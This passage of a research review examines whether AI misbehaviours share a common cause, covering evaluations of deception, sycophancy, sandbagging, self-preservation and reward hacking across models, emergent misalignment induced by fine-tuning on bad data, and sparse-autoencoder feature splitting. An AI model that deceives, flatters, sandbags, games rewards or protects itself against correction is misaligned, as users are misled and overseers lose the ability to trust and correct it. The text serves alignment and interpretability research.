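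The three motives also shared a dominant direction and differed mainly along directions with less variance. The shared direction may come from the prompts and the method rather than from a general sycophancy direction in the model. All three prompts describe a flexible, accommodating character, and subtracting the same neutral activations from each condition makes the differences more alike, as it did for the kinds of refusal.

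Adding eight directions for approval-seeking to neutral activations reproduced 98% of the effect of the approval-seeking persona prompt. The same method reproduced 86% of the effect for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing such directions while the model was following the persona prompt had less than 7% of the effect of deleting the layer's whole activation, so the model can produce the same behaviour without them. The three motives also relied largely on the same attention heads. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two motives, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance.

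Jain and colleagues did not test whether steering could turn one kind of agreement into another. Until someone does, the three motives they describe are better evidence that a model distinguishes kinds of social pressure than that it has three separate ways of giving in to it.

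## Whether harmful behaviours rise and fall together

Researchers can also study harmful dispositions without looking inside a model. If one direction controlled deception, flattery and dangerous advice, we might expect a model that does more of one to do more of the others. Three studies from 2026 tested this. Two compared released models' scores on many evaluations, and the third compared models before and after fine-tuning on bad data.

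### A general factor across 24 models

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user asks for help pitching a company that loses $90 on every customer, then cites experience at a start-up accelerator when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The models' average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66.

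To see whether the behaviours rise and fall together, they used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the next such sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each of these sums, called a component, accounts for a share of the total variance. PCA is equivalent to centring the scores and then taking their singular value decomposition.

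The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely account for more than about 14%. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. Petrova and Burden call the first component a general alignment factor and compare it with *g*, the general factor in human intelligence. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

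A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the component. The loadings were positive for 36 of the 37 behaviours, but varied widely. Avoiding strategic deception had a loading of 0.963, so the component explains 93% of its variance. Not sandbagging had a loading of 0.232, so the component explains only 5% of its variance. But nearly all the models did well on sandbagging, with an average score of 4.83, so there was little variation to explain.

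Some of the loadings are probably high because the behaviours overlap. The list includes deception, strategic deception, deception resistance and lying by omission, and the first two correlate at 0.93. Including several versions of one behaviour makes the first component larger.

The exception was self-preservation, with a loading of −0.113, which suggests only that it is not closely tied to the other behaviours. Petrova and Burden interpret the negative loading to mean that models with better general alignment show less self-preservation. But under their scoring rules a model gets a 5 for wanting to keep its own kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models were slightly more inclined to preserve themselves. Neither reading has much support, because with 24 models the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.113 runs from about −0.49 to 0.30.

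### Weaker correlations among OpenAI's models

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found much weaker correlations. They compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 public and internal evaluations, including tests of deception, sycophancy and medical advice. The average rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.107.

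With only 13 models, unrelated evaluations will often correlate by chance, and PCA will find a fairly large first component in any data. The researchers therefore ran a permutation test, shuffling each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times and recalculating the statistics each time. Shuffling keeps each evaluation's scores but removes any connection between evaluations, so it shows what chance alone would produce. The researchers also repeated the analysis after removing the part of each score that a model's results in science, maths and programming could predict.

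| Measure | Observed | Middle 95% of shuffled results | Observed, capability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between evaluations | 0.107 | −0.019 to 0.029 | 0.063 |
| Share of the first component | 28.2% | 15.3% to 20.8% | 28.8% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual scores on a left-out evaluation | 0.288 | −0.098 to 0.097 | 0.165 |

The evaluations have only a little in common. For the last row, the researchers fitted the first component to all the other evaluations and used it to predict the one left out. A correlation of 0.288 corresponds to about 8% of the variance. With correlations this low, a few behaviours would be poor proxies for the rest, although Petrova and Burden suggest that evaluators might save money by using them that way. Even two evaluations of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task) did not correlate strongly.

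The permutation test rules out chance, but it can't identify the common cause. The models are mostly successive releases from one company. If each generation improved on most evaluations, the scores would correlate even if every improvement had a separate cause.

At least two differences between the studies could explain why the average correlation was 0.54 in one and 0.107 in the other. Models from nine developers probably differ more in their overall alignment than models from one. Petrova and Burden also used one judge and one style of scenario, while the OpenAI evaluations had different formats and graders.

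Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to change many behaviours at once. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. It did better than a model given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Rewarding general helpfulness in the original mix of conversations produced no significant improvement.

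This is better evidence of a connection between the behaviours than correlations among released models, because the researchers controlled what differed. The model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations even when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, so the rise in refusals from 13.2% to 23.9% of answers probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The training may still have strengthened several separate dispositions rather than a single direction, because the full training set rewarded fifteen traits, and a conversation about health can reward honesty, caution and fairness together.

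### Eight behaviours after fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment allows a closer comparison, because researchers can misalign the same model in several ways. For their benchmark EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets, including insecure code, wrong maths and bad legal advice, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They measured how often each model showed each of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data so that the scores would reflect only broader misbehaviour.

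If a behaviour's rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The shift is the increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase. Rises from 70% to 85% and from 0% to 50% both give a shift of 0.5. The formula matters most for deception, because the original models already deceived in 40–70% of the tests, many of which pressured them to lie. The table shows average shifts over the 13 data sets.

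| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.698 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.333 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
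| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Fine-tuning on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts, had almost no effect on average (−0.02, compared with 0.23 for bad answers). The bad answers therefore caused the shifts, though each combination of model and data set had only one training run.

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate, the share of misaligned answers to the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used. Domingues and colleagues calculated this rate for all 104 fine-tuned models. It had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across the eight behaviours, but left 40.5% of the variance in the eight-behaviour profiles unexplained. Part of the mismatch may arise because the rate measures behaviour after fine-tuning, while the profiles measure how much behaviour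 changed.

Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median largest difference was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the researchers measured one model twice with different samples of questions. The pairs' average shifts differed by a median of only 0.041, close to the 0.035 (0.28/8) we would expect if a pair differed by 0.28 on one behaviour and agreed on the other seven. When the largest difference exceeded 0.20, it was in deception for 63% of pairs and in discrimination for 21%.

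The single rate can also miss misalignment altogether. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 on the open-ended questions but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuning on one set of wrong maths answers also gave a rate of 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception.

### The effective number of dimensions

An appendix to the paper estimates how many dimensions the eight shifts vary along. If λ₁ to λ₈ are the variances of the eight principal components, the effective dimensionality is

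D = (λ₁ + … + λ₈)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₈²)

D is 8 if all the components are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. For EMERGE it was 1.63, compared with about 7.38 after shuffling. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance and had positive loadings for all eight behaviours. The second accounted for 9.8% and was mostly deception, and the third accounted for 4.1% and was mostly CBRN.

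A value of 1.63 does not mean that there are only one or two kinds of emergent misalignment. Before the calculation, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each data set's average profile from the profiles for that data set, to separate the correlations between behaviours from the differences between data sets. This also removes any tendency for different data sets to cause different behaviours, for example for wrong maths to cause deception and insecure code to cause discrimination. The remaining variation is mainly in how the eight base models respond to the same data. Much of the first component may therefore be general susceptibility, which is high in Ministral and close to zero in Qwen3.8-27B.

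Deception and CBRN may also stand out partly because they are hard to judge. Two AI judges scored the answers, and the researchers measured their agreement with one person's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged about 0.6 over the eight behaviours, but was 0.44 and 0.36 for deception and 0.30 for CBRN. The researchers had only about 22 answers per behaviour for this comparison.

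Qwen3.8-27B's overall rate of misaligned behaviour hardly changed, going from 13.5% to 13.7%, although the training converged and the adapters were active during the tests. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's architecture limited the effect. Of its 64 layers, 48 use a state-space mechanism instead of ordinary attention to pass information between tokens, and the adapters did not modify that mechanism. This explanation seems incomplete, because the adapters did modify another part of all 64 layers, and Soligo and colleagues misaligned an older Qwen model with a single rank-1 adapter. Adding adapters to the state-space mechanism could test the explanation.

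Qwen3.8-27B is an example of how a general factor can arise without a common disposition. If fine-tuning has little effect on one model and a large effect on another, all eight behaviours will be low in the first and high in the second, even if each has its own direction.

### Other causes of a general factor

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed which harmful requests various models refused and found one dominant factor. It infers directly from this factor that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism, not through separate "safety circuits" for each. However, the factor describes only how models differ from one another. The paper also cites Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which is the right kind of evidence because it comes from inside individual models.

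Differences in how much safety training developers do could produce such a factor. A developer that works hard on honesty probably also works hard on privacy and manipulation, so all the scores would correlate even if each behaviour had its own training data and its own direction. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. In their ranking, Anthropic's three models are among the top four, and Mistral's three are the bottom three.

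General capability could also explain part of the general alignment factor. For example, in one scenario a user starts with questions about password safety and gradually moves to taking over someone else's account, and a model has to notice the change in order to refuse. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, capability correlated at 0.72 with the factor, so it could account for about half of the factor's variance. If the same holds for all 24 models, the part of the factor unrelated to capability accounts for about 29% of the total variance, compared with 60% for the whole factor.

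The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, may also add to the correlations. If it gave higher scores to a certain style of answer, models that wrote in that style would score higher on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden found that its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of 50 conversations, and that judges from OpenAI and Google rated Claude models higher by similar margins. This is good evidence that the judge did not favour Claude models, but the three judges could share a bias, which averaging their scores would not remove. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports such a bias in AI judges, whose ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not.

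A related problem is the halo effect, in which a judge who gives several scores to the same answer lets a good impression in one respect raise the other scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in AI judges of essays, though human raters usually showed at least as much of it in a like-for-like comparison. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness in Gemini models, but treats this only as co-occurrence in one evaluator's scores, because the same judge gave both scores together. The halo effect is less of a concern for Petrova and Burden's results, because they scored each scenario for only one behaviour.

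Even perfect measurements of independently trained models could show a general factor with no single cause. Psychologists have debated for a century whether *g*, the general factor in intelligence tests, has a single cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the sampling model, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916. In this model, test scores correlate because any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. Suppose that models differ in 100 unrelated properties, and that each of 37 behaviours depends equally on a random 54 of them. Two behaviours will share about 29 properties on average, which gives a correlation of 29/54, or 0.54, the same as the average that Petrova and Burden found. The first component would account for about 55% of the variance, close to their 60.2%, even though no property affects every behaviour.

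Finally, a pattern that holds between individuals may not hold within one. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives the example of speed and accuracy. Faster people tend to be more accurate, but when one person tries to go faster, that person's accuracy falls. Similarly, companies that train models to refuse dangerous requests may also train them to be honest. Within one model, though, a stronger tendency to refuse could make it lie by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question.

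### How one direction can give different profiles

Inferring separate directions from different behavioural profiles is just as risky. Domingues and colleagues conclude that a profile showing which behaviours changed describes emergent misalignment better than a single rate does. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but one direction could produce such a profile.

Suppose two models have rank-1 adapters that share the direction B but differ in A, and so in how strongly they push along B on each prompt. Each model misbehaves whenever its push is greater than 1. The first model's push is 1.5 on prompts that test deception and 0.5 on prompts that test discrimination, and the second model's is the reverse. The first model would only deceive and the second would only discriminate, but ablating B would stop both behaviours.

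The same push can also affect behaviours differently because some need less of it. Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 in deception but by less than 0.08 in every other behaviour. Before fine-tuning, it already deceived in about 70% of the tests, so a small push may have been enough to increase deception but too weak to cause much abuse or discrimination. For this explanation to hold, the push needed would also have to vary between models, since Qwen3-32B shifted less than Gemma-4-31B in deception but more in every other behaviour.

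Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that a fine-tuned model's alignment depends partly on the model it started from. On two large sets of questions, the original model's alignment scores had a statistically significant correlation with the fine-tuned model's scores for 60–85% of their misaligned models. The training data also affected the scores, since fine-tuning the same model on different data produced different results.

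*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a single steering vector varied widely between prompts and was often the opposite of the intended one. Different vectors can also have similar effects. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors derived from the same data but with different prompt formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but their average effects were similar. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard to steer with all of them.

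Changing one direction at a time within a single model is therefore a better test than comparing profiles across models. When Wang and colleagues did this in GPT-4o, different latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Repeating EMERGE's eight measurements while ablating a single direction would show which behaviours depend on it.

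## How features split as the dictionary grows

Wang and colleagues identified the ten SAE latents most effective at producing misalignment in GPT-4o, and six of them concerned sarcasm or something close to it. GPT-4o may have six separate features of this kind, or the SAE may have divided one feature among six latents. Their dictionary had 2.1 million entries, and larger dictionaries tend to contain more latents for the same subject. So one needs to know why latents split before using their number as evidence of how many directions a disposition has.

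### Why a sparsity penalty favours narrow latents

An SAE learns its directions and coefficients by minimising a loss, averaged over many activations h:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁(h) + f₂(h) + …)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, the coefficients f are never negative, and λ sets how much weight the sum of the coefficients gets relative to accuracy. The directions have length one because otherwise training could lower the second term without changing the reconstruction, by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction. Templeton and colleagues instead prevent this by multiplying each coefficient in that term by the length of its direction.

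*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the effect of the penalty with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and any coloured shape would activate two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that any coloured shape would activate only one.

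Suppose blue shifts the activation by a unit vector a, and square shifts it by a perpendicular unit vector s. The six-latent SAE reconstructs a blue square as a + s, with coefficients that add to 2. The nine-latent SAE has a latent with direction (a + s)/√2, and its coefficient is √2, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the nine-latent SAE has the lower loss for any λ above zero. But it has no single latent for the network's blue feature, only separate latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles.

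With ten colours and ten shapes, the combinations would need 100 latents instead of 20, so only a large dictionary has room for them.

The reconstruction term of the loss can also favour splitting. A single latent for San Francisco cannot reproduce the difference between a sentence about Alcatraz and one about the Presidio, but two latents can. Latents may therefore split because the model represents the topics differently, or only because using one latent for a combination of features lowers the sparsity penalty.

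### From base64 to San Francisco

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. One of their latents responded to base64, a format that writes binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Leask and colleagues recount that a larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one for the letters in such strings, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

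The following year, Templeton and colleagues compared three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The narrower latents had directions close to the original latent's.

Many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Excluding these, the dictionaries had roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working latents, and the number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast as these totals. It showed no sign of levelling off at a fixed number, though one example cannot establish a trend.

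The larger dictionaries also had latents with no counterpart in the smallest. Near the San Francisco latents, for instance, both had a group for earthquakes, but the smallest dictionary had nothing similar. A latent that appears only in a larger dictionary may thus be a fragment of a latent in the smaller one or something the smaller one missed.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues separated these two cases with a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already has an equivalent latent, the reconstruction includes the same contribution twice and gets worse.

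Testing every combination would take too long, so for each latent in the larger SAE, they instead found its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the smaller SAE. They called the latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, they set the threshold at 0.4.

Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. Reconstruction latents had to replace their counterparts, so the researchers swapped whole groups of latents linked by cosine similarities above the threshold. Adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups gradually turns the smaller SAE into the larger one. On average, both kinds of step reduced the error.

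When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger one (43%) had no close match in the smaller. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". Where it fires, squared error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and by 0.29 for the larger. Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller dictionaries omit some information instead of representing it coarsely.

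However, the threshold probably misclassifies some latents. In the colour example, the blue-square latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both blue and square, so it would narrowly count as a reconstruction latent. A latent that combined three perpendicular properties would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contained nothing new. Still, Shi and colleagues report that adding all the novel latents reduced the squared error by about 10%, so some of them must carry new information.

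Differences between training runs can't explain much of the novelty either. When Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of 3,072 latents from different random starting points, 94% of the latents in one had a match of at least 0.7 in the other.

The benefit of extra latents shrinks as the dictionary grows. The first doubling reduced the squared error by 18%, while the doubling from 49,152 to 98,304 latents reduced it by 6%. Either most of the later latents split information the SAE already captured, or they represent things so rare that they barely affect the average error.

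### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a blue-square latent would. To break up such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE. It represents each direction as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304.

The parts often make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, though the test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries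 divide into smaller meaningful units, so they are not atomic. On their account, no dictionary size gives a list of features that is both complete and atomic.

The evidence on atomicity is weaker than the evidence on completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a large part of a typical latent is missing from its list of parts. As Shi and colleagues point out, the meta-SAE also decomposes fixed directions, without testing when the parts are active or what the model does with them. One part of the latent for the Android operating system is Californian cities, presumably because texts about Android often mention Silicon Valley. The cities are associated with Android but are not part of the concept. A model could treat Android as a single unit and still represent it near California.

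### Absorption

When a base64 latent splits cleanly, its three pieces together cover the whole feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome kind of splitting, in which the general latent remains but stops firing on some of its cases.

Feature absorption arises when one feature, the child, occurs only together with another, the parent. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S" because the word always starts with S. Suppose that starting with S shifts the activation by a unit vector p, and being the word "short" adds a perpendicular unit vector c. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents to reconstruct p + c, and their coefficients add up to 2. Alternatively, the "short" latent can take the direction (p + c)/√2 and reconstruct the activation by itself, with a coefficient of about 1.41. The "starts with S"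 latent then does not activate on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the "short" latent has absorbed part of the parent feature.

In their simplest experiment, Chanin and colleagues built activations from four perpendicular features. The parent feature was present 25% of the time and one child 5% of the time. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbing solution when the child occurred only with its parent. At these frequencies, absorption lowers the average penalty for the parent and child latents from 0.30 to 0.27.

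The dependence does not have to be perfect. In a variant where the child appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences, the parent latent still fired when both were present, but with a coefficient of 0.67 instead of 1.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that, across a range of dictionaries between the faithful one and the absorbing one, the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Their proof uses a penalty that ignores the lengths of the directions. Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers only this range, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary shows absorption.

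The same thing happens in language models. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found). It did not fire on "short", but a separate latent for that word did. The "short" latent's cosine with a probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from the latent's direction.

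Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They measured how often the main latents for a letter did not activate on a word that a probe classified correctly, while one other latent clearly represented that letter instead. The average rate reached about 0.35 and rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses partial cases, but it depends on thresholds that the researchers chose by hand and covers only the first letters of words.

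A smaller dictionary can also cause problems. Shi and colleagues describe later work by Chanin's group on hedging, in which an SAE with fewer latents than features reduces its error by merging correlated features into one latent. They also cite SAEBench, which compared more than 200 SAEs. In every design, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe, but it worsened absorption in all but one.

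### Recovering features from a known list

No one has the correct list of features for a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on synthetic data. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated vectors of 64 numbers, each the sum of a few feature directions from a known list of 256. The experiment varied how many of the directions formed parent-child pairs, the sparsity penalty, and the dictionary size. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two.

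None of 200 SAEs recovered the whole list of features, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity with it of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. In one setting, Plascencia trained the SAEs for twice as long and saw almost no change. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained by a faster method, did no better, though 1,100 of them had only 128 latents and so could not have succeeded. The theory of absorption predicts that SAEs will merge a parent feature with its child, but none of them did.

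This is good evidence that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee correct features, but it may not apply well to SAEs for language models. The synthetic vectors contained at most about eight active features on average, whereas the 200 SAEs used between 75 and 123 latents at a time, counting even very weak ones. In a space of 64 dimensions, 64 independent directions are enough to rebuild any vector, so these SAEs hardly needed to find the true features. By contrast, Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs used only about 40 latents at a time in a space of 768 dimensions. Plascencia also tested only the basic SAE design, with one list of features.

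An SAE's design can greatly affect how many features it recovers. Shi and colleagues cite a synthetic test in which TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients and need no penalty, recovered 99.9% of the features, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered 0.03%.

### Training against splitting

Matryoshka is also the design that avoided the increase in absorption in SAEBench. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first using only the first part of its dictionary, then a larger part, and so on. The first part must cover every text with few latents, so those latents have to be general, and they have to activate even in cases that narrower latents later in the dictionary could cover. Shi and colleagues point out that this imposes a hierarchy in advance and doesn't show that the model uses one.

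*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty instead. Suppose a latent fires with a coefficient of 1 on each of 100 examples. If two latents with nearly the same direction take 50 examples each, the coefficients still add up to 100, so the usual penalty is the same either way. *C2R* adds a term that squares each latent's coefficients, sums them over a batch of examples and takes the square root. This term is √100 = 10 for the single latent and 2√50 ≈ 14.1 for the pair. It applies only to each latent and the one nearest to it in direction, weighted by their squared cosine, so it has little effect on unrelated latents.

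Jin and colleagues tested their added term on SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. The term reduced splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both, but reconstructed the activations less well. Jin and colleagues also prove that their term discourages both under a certain condition, which 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they checked satisfied.

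Less splitting doesn't necessarily make a dictionary more faithful to the model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress real distinctions when different features have similar directions. But their experiment shows that two dictionaries of the same size can reconstruct the same activations equally well and still divide a concept into different numbers of latents, so that number depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

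### Structure in the model or in the tool

The best evidence that an SAE can create splits comes from data with no finer structure. As Shi and colleagues report, Makelov and colleagues considered data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 latents with random directions had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalty weights up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also studied a two-valued property in GPT-2 Small concerning the order of names in a sentence. At least ten latents shared this property, and each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

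A sensible description isn't good evidence that a latent matches something in the model, either. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of an SAE at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. In an automated test of how well descriptions predict when latents fire, these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Shi and colleagues note that other tests, such as controlling a specific behaviour of GPT-2 with a few latents, do distinguish trained directions from random ones.

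Many splits, however, follow real distinctions. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase one, and a model needs to tell these apart to write correctly. But a model that distinguishes the parts of a concept may also represent the whole. Soligo and colleagues suggested that their "sexism" vector might be the general misalignment direction plus the direction for gender. A large SAE could lower its loss by giving that sum its own latent, and doing the same for the corresponding sums for medicine and finance. It would then have three misalignment latents, even though the model has one general misalignment direction.

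Splitting can also be a sign that a feature has more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found that some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, which lies in a two-dimensional subspace. An SAE can only add up fixed directions, so it may cover a circle with many latents, each for a short arc. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with five SAE designs, all of which used far more latents than such shapes have dimensions. In these cases the feature needs more than one direction, but far fewer than the number of latents.

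The subspace that a group of latents spans may thus be a better guide than the number of latents. In work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also describe, latents that failed to reappear in a new training run still lay mostly in a subspace that did reappear. Changing the latents one at a time would be a more direct test, because if they affect the model's behaviour differently, the model uses the distinctions between them. Shi and colleagues did not find a study that establishes this for the ten GPT-2 latents.

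### Reading neurons instead

One way to avoid choosing a dictionary size is to study the model's neurons instead. Each transformer layer contains attention and an MLP, which has several thousand or more neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed direction back, scaled by that number. The model's design fixes the number of neurons, so they can't split as dictionary features do.

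Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the latents they sampled had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to describe than randomly chosen neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used this result to trace which parts of a model produce an output.

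This need not conflict with the earlier comparison, because a sparse basis can still be hard to describe. A basis is sparse if only a few of its units are needed at a time, but each unit may respond to a mixture of things.

Using neurons instead of dictionary features would solve only part of the problem for dispositions. Every researcher would have the same list of units, and no sparsity penalty would favor units that stand for combinations of features. But a model might spread its tendency to deceive over hundreds of neurons, each with a clear job, and researchers would still have to decide whether those neurons act as one mechanism. The number of neurons would reflect how the model divides its work, not necessarily how many kinds of deception it has. Studying only neurons also leaves out attention heads, which matter for at least some dispositions, such as sycophancy.

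### From place names to dispositions

These studies traced splits in latents for text formats, places and spelling. None of them followed a latent for misalignment, deception or refusal from a small dictionary to a large one, so they did not test whether latents for dispositions split in the same way.

Dispositions may split in the same way, because they have natural subtypes and a subtype often implies the general case, which is the condition for absorption. For example, a model that falsely denies knowing an answer is also lying. A latent for such denials could absorb part of a general lying latent, which would then not activate on them. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where such gaps would matter. But a disposition may affect a whole answer, while most of the examples above concern single words or short phrases, so dispositions may split at a quite different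 rate.

The persona latents in GPT-4o offer a partial test. Different latents led to different kinds of misbehaviour, so they are not just duplicates of one feature. But their directions were unusually similar, so they may share a general component. Both results come from a single dictionary size. Joad and colleagues looked for refusal latents in dictionaries of 16,384 entries, less than a hundredth the size of the GPT-4o dictionary, so the numbers of latents found in the two studies are not comparable.

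One could settle this by training SAEs of several sizes on the same layer of a misaligned model, searching each one for latents that produce misalignment, and recording how many there are, how many dimensions their directions span, and whether their effects differ. If the number of latents grew with the dictionary while the number of dimensions and the range of effects stayed the same, the extra latents would be a product of the SAE.

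## What splitting does to ablation

A large SAE might split one general misalignment direction into separate latents for misaligned answers about gender, medicine and finance. To remove the misalignment, a developer could set some of these latents to zero, or project one or more directions out of every activation. These interventions can have very different results, even when they are based on the same latents.

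### An example with three latents

Let p be the direction of general misalignment, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be directions for the three topics. All four have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The latents have the directions

dᵢ = 0.8p + 0.6uᵢ

Each of these also has length one, and its cosine with each of the others is 0.64. Suppose a misaligned answer about medicine has activation d₂ and only latent 2 is active on it.

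Setting latent 1 to zero leaves this activation unchanged, because latent 1 was already at zero. Projecting out d₁ has a partial effect. Since d₁·d₂ = 0.64, the result is

d₂ − 0.64d₁ = 0.288p + 0.6u₂ − 0.384u₁

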